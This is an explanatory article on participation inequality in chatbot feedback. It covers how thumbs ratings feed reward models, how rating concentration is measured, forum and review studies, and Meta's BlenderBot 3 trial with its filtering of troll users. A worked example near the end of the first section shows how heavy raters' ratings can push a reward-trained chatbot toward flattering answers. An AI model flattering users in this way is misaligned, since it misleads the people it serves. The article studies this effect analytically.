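# Participation inequality and heavy users in chatbot feedback

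## From a thumbs-up to a trained model

Participation inequality means that a small share of a community's members produce most of its contributions. Under the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb for online forums, 90% of members only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% write most of what appears. Users of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI can contribute by rating answers with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, in some products, an emoji. A rating that a user gives on purpose is explicit feedback, and the share of a chatbot's messages that receive one is its feedback rate. Developers use these ratings to compare versions of a model, and some also train on them.

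Most messages get no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for programmers, followed 372 users for nine weeks and found thumbs on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. With so few ratings, a handful of heavy raters, people who rate far more often than most, could supply a large share of them. Heavy raters are not necessarily heavy users, who use the product far more than most but may never rate anything. No company appears to have published how its ratings divide among its users, so the size of the problem in commercial chatbots has to be inferred, although how ratings shape a model is better documented.

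### The click and its label

A user who rates a chatbot's answer sends the company the conversation as well as the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

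The developer next turns the click into a number. The fullest public account of this is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart that Meta AI users can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. Each training example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's response and a label, which was 1 if the response had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, the team raised their share to 10% of the one million training examples. This increased the weight of a message with a heart, relative to one without, by a factor of about 111.

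If the developer labels a thumbs-up 1 and a thumbs-down 0 and discards every unrated message, people who never rate have no effect on the labels. Labels can also use a finer scale. *WildReward* (2026) describes a model that learns from real conversations, with each response labeled from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The training data excludes neutral or ambiguous cases.

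### The reward model as a classifier

The labelled examples train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. Han and colleagues started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its output layer, which normally produces text, with one that gives a single probability: the chance that this response receives a heart. Training adjusts the model to make a quantity called the binary cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

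L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The index i runs over the labelled responses, yᵢ is the label (1 or 0), and pᵢ is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. Only one half of each bracket is nonzero, depending on the label. If the user clicked approval, the term is about 0.1 when the model had predicted 0.9 and about 2.3 when it had predicted 0.1. Large errors therefore add much more to the loss than small ones, and training reduces the loss by moving the predictions toward the labels.

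When the data consist of thumbs, this sum has one term per rating, and nothing in a term records who gave it. If person k gave nₖ ratings, the same loss splits by person:

L = Σₖ (the sum of person k's nₖ terms)

Someone with 500 ratings has 500 terms pulling on the model, and someone with one rating has one. The simplest case makes the weight exact. Suppose the model must assign a single probability p to all answers of a certain kind. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

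p = Σₖ (nₖ / N) aₖ

where N is the total number of ratings and aₖ is the share of person k's ratings that are positive. The best prediction is an average over people in which each person's weight is their share of the ratings. Dividing the loss by N, as most training software does, leaves that weighting unchanged.

A real reward model can give different scores to different conversations, which limits any one person's influence. Five hundred ratings of programming help, for example, mostly affect how the model scores programming help. But the model uses the same parameters to score every conversation, so heavy raters' preference for a general trait, such as a cheerful tone, can also affect the scores in everyone else's conversations.

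Training on single clicks differs from standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model then learns from these pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes the common choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their reward scores. A rater's general generosity cancels out in this comparison because it raises both responses' scores equally. With single clicks, a person who approves of nearly everything raises the predicted score of whatever they talk about.

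Single clicks also make it harder to tell what the user was rating, because a thumbs-up at the end of a long exchange may reflect an earlier answer or the user's mood more than the final answer. To test how much accuracy is lost by training on single ratings, Han and colleagues took a public Anthropic data set of paired comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. A reward model trained on these labels ranked pairs with an accuracy only 3% below that of the standard method, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This is good evidence that the format works, but it doesn't show how well it works with volunteers, because annotators had judged every pair in the original data rather than choosing when to click.

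### Training the chatbot against the score

At this stage, the reward model scores responses in place of users, so nobody needs to click. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop in general terms. The chatbot writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. At Meta, Han and colleagues had the chatbot write four responses to each prompt, used the selected one for the update, and applied a penalty that kept the new model from drifting too far from the old one. A rating from months earlier can influence the scores of thousands of responses that no user has seen.

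Developers rarely rely on clicks alone. Meta's team combined the heart model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI also uses several signals and says that their relative weights shape the trained model's behaviour. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that these include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports an earlier use, in which ratings of non-factual ChatGPT answers helped train reward models for GPT-4. A heavy rater's influence therefore depends on both their share of the ratings and the weight the developer gives to ratings as a whole, and outsiders usually know neither.

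The same kind of feedback can also affect which models are released. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, with a small number of users trying the candidate model. It looks at thumbs ratings among other measures. Han and colleagues recommend checking a candidate's predicted rate of heart reactions before release. If the same unrepresentative group dominates both the training data and the test, the trained model will tend to pass.

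### Three skews in the ratings

Chatbot ratings are subject to self-selection bias because people choose whether to rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The association was statistically significant but weak (0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1). Of 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, about a third did not know that they could. The sample probably overrepresents engaged users, since the researchers recruited partly on AI forums and screened paid participants for chatbot use and feedback. Respondents were also early adopters who used ChatGPT in its first months, when surveys put its use among American adults at around 15%. The survey therefore shows a pattern within this group, but it cannot establish what proportion of all ChatGPT users rate responses.

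Among people who rate responses, some do so far more often than others. Of the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These answers rely on memory and don't show whether a few people might give hundreds of ratings. A developer could count ratings per account, but only while the ratings still carry some identifier. Anthropic separates feedback from the user ID before using it. This protects privacy, but unless an anonymous code replaces the ID, the people who train the model can't tell that 500 ratings came from one person.

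A third distortion would remain even if everyone gave the same number of ratings, because people choose which experiences to rate. Delight and annoyance prompt clicks more readily than a merely adequate answer does, and the result is extremity, a surplus of very good and very bad ratings over middling ones. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, put the problem in the language of missing data. Let Y be 1 if an answer was satisfactory and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the user rated it. The developer wants the average of Y over all answers, but the ratings give only its average over answers with R = 1. The two differ whenever the chance of a rating depends on Y. If a share q of answers is satisfactory, and dissatisfied users are c times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the positive share among the ratings is

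q / (q + c(1 − q))

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this with 20,000 responses that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted 62% as satisfactory and made simulated users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad response as on a good one. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. By the formula above, a single value of c just under 5 would produce the same gap. Because they chose the strength of the bias, the simulation shows how misleading ratings can be but doesn't measure how misleading they are in practice. They also cite a real deployment where satisfaction was 34% according to ratings and 83% after correction. An earlier version of their own method produced the corrected figure, and no independent labels confirm it.

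### Measuring concentration

Participation inequality describes the skew in how many ratings each person gives. One of three figures that summarise it is the top share, the portion of all ratings that come from the most active raters, such as the top 1%. The top share is easy to understand, but its value depends on the cutoff chosen.

The effective number of raters avoids that choice. It is the number of equally active raters that would give the same concentration as the actual, unequal group:

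(Σ nₖ)² / Σ nₖ²

The formula returns 100 if 100 people each give the same number of ratings, and close to 1 if one person gives nearly all of them. Survey researchers use the same formula with each respondent's statistical weight in place of nₖ, as in Q Research Software's *Kish's Effective Sample Size Formula*.

The third figure, the design effect, is the factor by which repeated ratings from the same people inflate the variance of an average. It comes from surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood, where neighbours resemble one another and the tenth interview on a street adds less than the first. The formula is

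1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person, and b measures how many ratings come from the same source. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the formula in 1965 for groups of equal size. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, derived a version for unequal groups. Their model assumes that all observations have the same variance, that any two from the same group have correlation ρ, and that observations from different groups have none. The variance of the total then contains N terms for the ratings themselves and ρ times nₖ(nₖ − 1) for the pairs within each person. Dividing by what N independent ratings would give yields the formula above with

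b = Σ nₖ² / Σ nₖ

Here, b is the number of ratings given by the person who submitted a randomly drawn rating, which can be far larger than the ordinary average per person. Lynn and Gabler (2005), in *Survey Methodology*, showed that planners who use the ordinary average instead can underestimate b. In the Norwegian part of the European Social Survey, where group sizes varied widely, the average was 19 and the correct b was 44.

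An invented example shows the size these effects can reach. Suppose that 1,000 people rate a chatbot's answers as follows.

| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 65% |
| 90 | 20 | 1,800 | 23% |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 12% |

The top 1% of raters supply 65% of the 7,700 ratings. The squares of each person's rating count add up to 2,536,900, so the effective number of raters is 7,700² / 2,536,900, or about 23. The average person gave 7.7 ratings, but b, the average weighted by each person's number of ratings, is about 329. If a person's ratings mildly resemble one another (ρ = 0.1), the design effect is about 34, and the 7,700 ratings carry as much information as about 230 independent ones. They would count in full if ρ were 0, and as about 23 if ρ were 1, meaning each person always gave the same verdict.

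Ignoring the design effect makes results look more certain than they are. Han and colleagues computed the confidence intervals for their live test as if each prompt were an independent trial, which amounts to assuming a design effect of 1.

The design effect measures only the loss of precision. If the ten heavy raters had the same tastes as everyone else, their 5,000 ratings would make the average less precise than it looks but would not bias it. Suppose instead that they approve of flattering answers 80% of the time, the other 990 people approve of them 40% of the time, and everyone approves of plain answers half the time. The pooled approval of flattering answers is then 66%, and collecting more ratings in the same proportions would only make that estimate more precise. A reward model that matches the pooled ratings will score flattering answers above plain ones, and training will push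 the chatbot toward flattery, although 990 of the 1,000 raters approve of flattering answers less often than plain ones. Counting each person once would put approval of flattering answers at about 40% and reverse the ranking.

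## Online forums and product reviews

The 90-9-1 rule comes from research on discussion boards that began before most people had used the web. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, popularized it in *Participation Inequality* (2006), which credits the first thorough study of the pattern to Will Hill, his colleague at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. According to Nielsen (2024), in *UX Roundup*, 1% of users supply about 90% of contributions, 9% supply about 10%, and the other 90% supply almost nothing. In the 2006 article, he wrote that a company that relies on web postings for customer feedback is "getting an unrepresentative sample".

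The rule combines two claims, that most people contribute nothing and that a very few of the rest contribute nearly everything. A count of contributions can support one claim without supporting the other.

### Counting the contributors

Hill's own data were less lopsided than the rule. *The Dynamics of Mass Interaction* (1998), which he wrote with Whittaker, Terveen and colleagues, analysed 2.15 million messages that 659,450 people had posted over six months on Usenet, a discussion network older than the web. According to a mailing-list copy of Nielsen's article, *Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web*, people who posted only once wrote 27% of the messages, about as many as the most active 3%, who wrote 25%.

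Van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, tested the rule on four moderated support sites, for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. Of their 63,990 registered members, 19.4% had ever posted. The top 1% of each site's members, ranked by number of posts, wrote between 59% (problem drinking) and 75% (smoking) of its posts, and the next 9% wrote between 24% and 37%.

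Van Mierlo concluded that the rule held, but it held only loosely. He set the groups at 1%, 9% and 90% of members, so the only test was how much each group wrote, and the top 1% wrote well under 90% of the posts. His totals also imply that the bottom group was not entirely silent, since about 6,000 of its 57,590 members had posted, on average between one and two times each.

He could count only registered members, although anyone could read the sites. Including silent readers makes a community look more unequal without any change in what people do. If 1,000 people post and 9,000 only read, the top 1% of the community is 100 people. If the readers are left out, the top 1% is the ten busiest posters, who can't have written more than the 100 did. *Who Contributes to the Knowledge Sharing Economy?* (2015) includes silent readers in one of the most extreme figures in this literature, reporting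 that 0.1% of CNN's audience on Twitter produced half of its tweets. Likewise, when ranked by ratings given, the top 1% of a chatbot's users is a larger group than the top 1% of its raters and will supply a larger share of the ratings.

Several later counts exclude people who never post. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, looked for the smallest group of active users who produced half the content on Facebook, Twitter and Amazon. Chhabra and Iyengar (2019), in *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A Portals*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, examined 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news portal.

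| Platform and period | Most active contributors | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, New Orleans network, three years | 7% | Half of wall posts |
| Twitter, three months of 2009 | 2.4% | Half of tweets |
| Amazon film reviews, 1997–2012 | 4% | Half of reviews |
| Stack Overflow, up to August 2016 | 1% | 51% of answers, 17% of questions |
| Naver News, 2008–2020 | 10% | Half of comments, on average |

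All five are unequal, but the figures depend heavily on how long the researchers collected data. In a single week, 5.8% of active Twitter users wrote half the tweets, compared with 2.4% over three months. The heavy group grew only from about 232,000 people to 294,000, while the number of people who had tweeted at all tripled from 4 million to 12 million, because a longer window picks up more people who post once or twice. For the same reason, chatbot feedback collected over a year would probably look more concentrated than feedback collected over a week.

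The most active users also tend to remain the most active. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 72% of the Facebook users in the most active group in the first year were still in it in the third. If chatbot raters behave similarly, a company that retrains on new feedback will keep relying on feedback from many of the same people.

The choice of measure can make a skewed community look fairly even. Van Mierlo, Hyatt and Ching (2016), in *Employing the Gini coefficient to measure participation inequality*, returned to the four health sites and calculated Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone posts equally, to 1, when one person writes everything. The values lay between 0.15 and 0.37, which suggests only moderate inequality. But each value covered a single quarter and excluded members who had not posted in it. The paper also sorted the remaining members into fifths, which hides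 any concentration within the most active fifth.

On Stack Overflow, answers come from a smaller group of users than questions do. The top 1% of contributors gave half the answers but asked about a sixth of the questions, while the least active 95% asked 56% of the questions. A likely reason is that people ask when they are stuck, whereas answering is optional work that the site rewards with points and badges. Prompting a chatbot is more like asking a question, and rating its response is more like answering one, because the user already has what they came for. Ratings could therefore be much more concentrated than use, but data on heavy users wouldn't show by how much.

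Some communities depart a long way from the rule, partly because their members have a stake in the subject. In a Facebook group for people with narcolepsy after a flu vaccination, described in *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination*, 60% of the 774 members had joined a discussion, though ten people wrote 35% of the comments. Paying participants can also reduce the inequality, as it did in a four-week experiment reported in TU Dresden's *New Paper* (2025), in which 520 people discussed politics in private Reddit communities.

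### Why product ratings form a J

Post counts show who contributes, but star ratings give better evidence of whether contributors' opinions differ from everyone else's. On Amazon and similar sites, a typical product has many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between, so a bar chart of the ratings looks roughly like the letter J.

*Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (Hu, Zhang and Pavlou, 2009) proposes two causes of the J shape. The first is purchasing bias. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so those who would have given a novel two stars tend not to buy or review it. The second is underreporting bias. Buyers with moderate views are less likely to write a review than buyers who are delighted or angry.

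Who buys a product and who reviews it can both skew its ratings. Suppose 1,000 people buy a product, most of them already inclined to like it, and 20% of those with extreme opinions write a review, compared with 2% of those with moderate opinions.

| Buyer's opinion | Buyers | Chance of reviewing | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 stars | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 3 stars | 250 | 2% | 5 |
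| 4 stars | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 5 stars | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Buyers' opinions have a single peak at four stars. The reviews have a large peak at five stars and a small peak at one, although delighted and angry buyers are equally likely to write. The average also rises, from 3.6 stars among buyers to 3.9 among reviewers, because more buyers loved the product than hated it. If more buyers had hated it, the same reviewing habits would have lowered the average.

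To see what ratings look like without this selection, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou asked everyone in a group to rate a music album that also had reviews on Amazon. The Amazon ratings clustered at the extremes, while the group's ratings had a single peak nearer the middle, as expected if people who don't normally post reviews hold moderate views. The experiment covered only one album and one group. Because the researchers chose the album, it also removed purchasing bias along with underreporting, so it can't show how much each contributes to the J-shaped distribution.

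Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) assembled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms for *The Polarity of Online Reviews*. Most platforms had many ratings at the top of the scale, some at the bottom and few in the middle. This pattern was stronger on platforms where customers were more selective about what they reviewed. People who wrote many reviews gave less extreme ratings than people who wrote few.

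That last result makes sense if the number of reviews a person writes is a rough guide to how selective they are. Someone who reviews every restaurant they visit has to include the forgettable ones, while someone who writes one review a year probably writes about the best meal or the worst. On this explanation, the share of experiences a person rates is what matters, and a large total doesn't guarantee a large share. A chatbot user who rates 200 of the 20,000 answers they receive has rated one in a hundred, and could have picked only the answers that pleased or annoyed them most.

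### The first buyers

Ratings can mislead even when every buyer leaves one, because the first people to buy a product may have unusual tastes. Li and Hitt (2008), in *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, modelled this and tested the model on Amazon book reviews. In simplified form, suppose that a buyer's rating is

r = q + x

where q is the part of the book's appeal that everyone shares and x is how well it suits this buyer in particular. The average rating is then q plus the average x of the people who have bought the book so far. If an author's fans buy first, their x is high and the early average overstates how much a typical reader will enjoy the book. The average falls as other readers arrive, although the book has not changed.

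Li and Hitt found declines of this kind in the Amazon data. Ratings could also fall for other reasons, such as later reviewers reacting against early praise. The larger concern in their model is that readers who take the fans' average rating at face value buy books they won't enjoy, and end up worse off than if they had allowed for who wrote the early reviews. Publishers have little reason to correct this mistake. The model implies that a seller can gain by setting prices and targeting advertising so that the people most likely to enjoy a book buy it first.

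The bias can go in the opposite direction if early buyers are harder to please than later ones. A chatbot's early adopters may differ from later users in what they ask and what they like, so the direction of the bias has to be measured.

### Frequent raters and extreme ratings

Review data suggest that participation inequality and extreme ratings are separate problems. On Amazon, 4% of film reviewers wrote half the reviews. If they resembled the frequent reviewers in Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl's data, their ratings were milder than average, and more of the extreme ratings would have come from the many people who reviewed only one or two films.

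Frequent reviewers may also be useful. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 2.5% of users wrote half of the Amazon reviews that at least one reader had marked as helpful. All of these users were also among the 4% who wrote the most reviews. A single helpful vote is a weak test of quality, and prolific reviewers have more chances to receive one, but the finding does not support the idea that the most active contributors mainly produce noise.

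If different people cause the two skews, correcting one can worsen the other. For example, ten frequent raters might give 50 ratings each, a fifth of which are extreme, while 500 occasional raters give one each, four-fifths of which are extreme. Half of the 1,000 ratings would then be extreme. Counting each person equally would remove the frequent raters' extra weight but raise the extreme share to 79%, because nearly all the weight would belong to people who rate only when they feel strongly.

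In news comments on Naver, by contrast, the people who commented most were also the harshest. Kim and Noh used a language model to classify samples of comments and found that 60% of those from the most active 1% of commenters were uncivil or hateful, compared with 39% of those from the least active 40%. Hostility isn't the same as an extreme rating, and the data cover only the most visible comments on heavily read articles. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that frequent contributors are always moderate.

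Heavy reviewers and heavy commenters probably have different motives. A person who reviews every film they watch is keeping a record, while a person who comments on politics all day may do it out of anger. Similarly, some heavy raters of chatbots may rate nearly every answer out of habit, and others may rate only when the chatbot irritates them, which could be often if they use it heavily. A company could tell the two groups apart by comparing the number of ratings each person gives with the number of answers they receive.

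### From public reviews to private buttons

Some of the conditions behind these patterns also apply to a thumbs-up button. Clicking it takes some effort, though far less than writing a review. Nielsen lists making it easier to contribute among the remedies for participation inequality, but he expects it to help only somewhat. The 0.6% feedback rate in the programming tool shows that even one-click buttons can go almost unused. With so few answers rated, users are probably still more likely to rate the ones they feel strongly about.

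Chatbot feedback also has a counterpart to purchasing bias. People who dislike a chatbot can stop using it, and those who stay bring it the tasks they think it handles well. Ratings may be favourable partly because dissatisfied users have left.

Chatbot feedback also normally lacks an audience, because a thumbs-up in a chat window goes only to the company. A prolific reviewer can earn a following, a badge or a high rank, and points and privileges are part of what draws people into answering thousands of questions on Stack Overflow. Chatbot users have less reason to rate hundreds of answers, so the top raters may account for a smaller share of ratings than the top reviewers on a shopping site. But the people who would have rated for recognition may also be the ones who cover middling experiences, and without them the remaining ratings could be more extreme. The forum and review studies can't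 show which effect is larger, because the people they observed knew that others could see their posts.

Chatbot users also can't see how others rated an answer, so one person's rating can't directly sway the next person's. Someone reviewing a book on Amazon can see its average rating and may follow it, argue with it or decide that there's nothing left to add. Private ratings are therefore more independent of one another than public ones, at least when they come from different people.

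Heavy raters also have more influence on a chatbot than on a reviewed product. Someone who reviews 500 films normally adds one rating to each film's average, so their influence on any single film is small. If the same person rates 500 chatbot answers, all 500 ratings can go into one reward model. Review sites limit each member's influence almost by accident, because active members' ratings are spread over many products, but a chatbot company would have to set a limit deliberately.

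Shoppers who suspect that fans wrote a product's early reviews can discount the average rating, read the three-star reviews or look up what else a reviewer liked. Chatbot users can't protect themselves in this way, because after a company trains a model on early users' ratings, later users see only the chatbot's behaviour, with no record of whose ratings shaped it.

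## BlenderBot 3's public trial

In August 2022, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta opened a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. The model is obsolete, but the trial left an unusually full record of explicit feedback. Meta published how often users rated the chatbot's messages, paid other people to check those ratings, and trained a new model partly on them.

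### Thumbs and a menu of reasons

Each message from the chatbot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. Meta (2022) said at the launch that users who chose thumbs-down could also say why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the menu of reasons. Users could mark a message as spam or ads, as off topic or ignoring them, as rude or inappropriate, or as nonsensical or incorrect. A fifth option, for any other reason, opened a text box.

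In the first published figures, users liked 3.41% of messages from the 3-billion-parameter version of the model and 4.0% of messages from the 175-billion-parameter version. They marked 1.15% of the larger version's messages as off topic and 1.1% as nonsensical, and used the other reasons less often. The feedback rate for the larger version was therefore at least 6%, ten times the rate in the programming tool and far above the 0.1% of messages that later received a heart in Meta AI.

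The setting probably explains part of the difference. A permanent on-screen banner told users that the model had faults and that their feedback could help improve it. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), a companion study of the interface, argues that design is likely to affect how readily people give feedback. People who visit a research demonstration may also expect to evaluate it, while people using a commercial assistant usually want help with a task.

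Meta then asked crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, to rate a sample of the same messages. Gilbert and colleagues report that the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The two groups agreed less about the reasons. For the small version, crowdworkers complained more often that a message was off topic, and users complained more often that it was rude.

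A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) published a larger analysis, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, of 227,637 conversations held between August and November 2022 by people who had agreed to share them. Of these users, 31% rated at least one message, and 19% of the conversations contained a rating. Users liked about 2% of the chatbot's messages and disliked about 2%. These rates are lower than the first published ones, perhaps because the novelty had worn off or because people who share their conversations behave differently.

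Rating was thus much more widespread than posting is under the 90-9-1 rule. But the 31% includes anyone who clicked once, so a few of those people could have supplied most of the ratings.

Crowdworkers judged samples of these messages too, three to a message, and the majority decided whether it was good or bad.

| User's reaction | Messages | Share crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
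| Like | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Dislike: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Dislike: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Dislike: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Dislike: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Likes added little information, because crowdworkers approved of most unrated messages too. Dislikes were more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of about half of the disliked messages. That is much weaker agreement than the 79% in the first check, which used a different sample. Neither figure measures how often users were wrong, because users knew what they had wanted from the conversation, while crowdworkers reading it afterwards had to guess.

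### Who came to talk

Some users came to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. About a quarter were adversarial by this definition. They acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, and lowering it to 1% raises the share to 47%.

Crowdworkers rated 75% of the human messages in standard conversations as good, but 46% of those in adversarial ones. Their ratings of the chatbot's messages differed less, with 86% rated good in standard conversations and 77% in adversarial ones.

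Users who misbehaved rated messages less often than other users did. Users rated about 3% of the chatbot's messages in adversarial conversations, compared with about 5% in standard ones. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the chatbot's messages, so at those rates they supplied only about a fifth of the ratings. Many of those ratings also seem to have been sincere. When users in adversarial conversations called a message off topic or nonsensical, crowdworkers agreed with them slightly more often than with users in standard conversations. Their likes were less reliable. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages they had liked, compared with 92% in standard conversations.

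The mix of early adopters also depended on how they had heard about the chatbot. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group through advertisements, and these people were much less hostile and talked much less about divisive politics than later visitors. After the launch brought press coverage and social media posts, many visitors wanted to discuss Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Feedback from the two groups would have represented different sets of users, although both used much the same product in the same year.

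### Judging a person by their whole record

Meta's researchers expected some users to mislabel messages on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from helpful users ("helpers") and ignore the rest ("trolls"). One approach is to examine each rating and discard those that look wrong. The other is to give each user a trust score based on all their labels and exclude users who score badly.

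An invented example shows why the second approach can work better. Suppose a model predicts the correct label 80% of the time. One user in ten is a troll who always gives the wrong label, and everyone else always gives the right one. Honest users then disagree with the model on 20% of their ratings, and trolls on 80%. Because there are nine times as many honest users, they account for 69% of all disagreements. A developer who discarded every rating that conflicted with the model would mostly discard honest ones.

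Now suppose everyone has given ten ratings, and the developer removes anyone who disagrees with the model on more than half of them. If the model's mistakes are independent, this removes 97% of the trolls and fewer than 1% of the honest users, because six disagreements out of ten are much stronger evidence about a person than a single disagreement.

The version that Xu and colleagues later applied to BlenderBot's thumbs works in four steps:

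1. Divide the ratings into several parts, set one part aside, and train a model on the others.
2. Use that model to predict the ratings in the part set aside, and repeat until every rating has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
3. For each user, calculate the share of ratings that disagree with the predictions.
4. Remove the feedback of every user whose share exceeds a chosen threshold, and train the final model on what remains.

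Ju and colleagues tested their methods on a benchmark that mixed helpers with several types of troll, where the task was to learn to tell safe language from toxic language. Methods that judged each user as a whole did best in a variety of settings, although they failed against one type of troll. A smaller test on conversations from a real deployment gave similar results. However, the users in the benchmark were artificial, and each had about ten messages.

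Real raters often provide much less evidence. In the public trial data, conversations with any ratings had about 2.5 on average. When each person gives only one rating, judging the user is the same as judging the rating. In the invented example, the filter would then remove 20% of honest users, compared with under 1% when each has given ten ratings. Such a filter can increase participation inequality among the remaining ratings because it discards honest occasional raters more often than honest heavy raters.

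The filter also measures agreement with other people, which is not quite the same as honesty. Someone with unusual but sincere tastes will repeatedly disagree with the model, just as a troll does. The model is trained on the pooled ratings, in which heavy raters count most, so if they dominate a subject, their preferences become the standard for judging everyone else. A heavy rater's own ratings may even make them look trustworthy, since the model used to check some of those ratings can have been trained on the rest.

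In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan raises a related objection, that coordinated trolls may overwhelm the method if they are numerous and consistent with one another. He proposes borrowing from automated essay scoring, where researchers model the habits of each rater. Essay scoring has an advantage, though, because several people can mark the same essay, whereas normally only one person sees the answer in a private chat.

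Even a perfect trust score doesn't limit how much one person counts. If a sincere user gives 500 ratings, the filter keeps all of them.

### Training BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the trial's feedback to build an improved model, BlenderBot 3x. They began with reward models that classified messages as good or bad, and tested these models on messages that three crowdworkers had all rated the same way.

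| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% |
| Users' thumbs, after removing distrusted users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

Removing distrusted users improved results by 1.3 percentage points, a modest gain for a method designed to deal with trolls. The trolls may have done little damage, since people in adversarial conversations gave fewer ratings, and those were often sincere. Another possible explanation is that most users had given too few ratings for the filter to judge them well.

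Replacing volunteers with paid workers made a bigger difference. A reward model trained on 1,931 messages labelled by crowdworkers reached 82.5% accuracy, higher than the model trained on about 80,000 thumbs ratings from users. Once the team had about 19,000 crowdworker labels, adding all of the thumbs ratings raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because other crowdworkers' opinions decided which answers counted as correct. If users and crowdworkers want different things from a chatbot, a model that learned users' tastes perfectly would still lose points. The 80,000 thumbs may also have helped so little because many came from the same people, and so carried less information than the same number from different people would have. The published accuracy figures can't separate this effect from careless clicking or from users' choice of which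 messages to rate.

The team next tried several ways of improving the small version of the chatbot. They trained it to imitate good responses, and for bad ones they used a technique called Cringe loss, which makes each word of a bad response less likely relative to other words the model might have produced. They measured progress by the score from their main reward model and by the word overlap between the chatbot's responses and ones written by experts.

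Training directly on the messages that users had rated raised the reward score from 83.3% to 85.1% but lowered the overlap from 16.5 to 15.2. When the team instead trained a reward model on the thumbs ratings and used it to label the unrated messages as well, the reward score reached 89.5% and the overlap 16.8. Adding crowdworker and safety data to the reward model's training raised them to 90.4% and 17.5.

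Users had rated about 4% of the chatbot's messages, and a model of their preferences supplied labels for the other 96%. Most of the benefit from users' clicks came from these predicted labels, which also extend any bias in the clicks to messages that nobody rated.

The team repeated the process three times for the final, large version. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. In a live test with 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of its messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for its predecessor.

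These gains are substantial, but they didn't come only from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reward model behind them was also trained on data from crowdworkers and existing safety data, and the team added hand-written rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. The team also discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages, again judging the person as well as the rating.

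### Can so few ratings validate a chatbot?

Gilbert and colleagues doubted that users' ratings could show how well BlenderBot 3 was working. They argued that if people only click on exceptionally good or bad messages, the chatbot may be far more inappropriate or unhelpful than the ratings suggest. They also thought the menu of reasons was too narrow. If a response is accurate, polite and on topic but still off-putting, the user can only choose "other".

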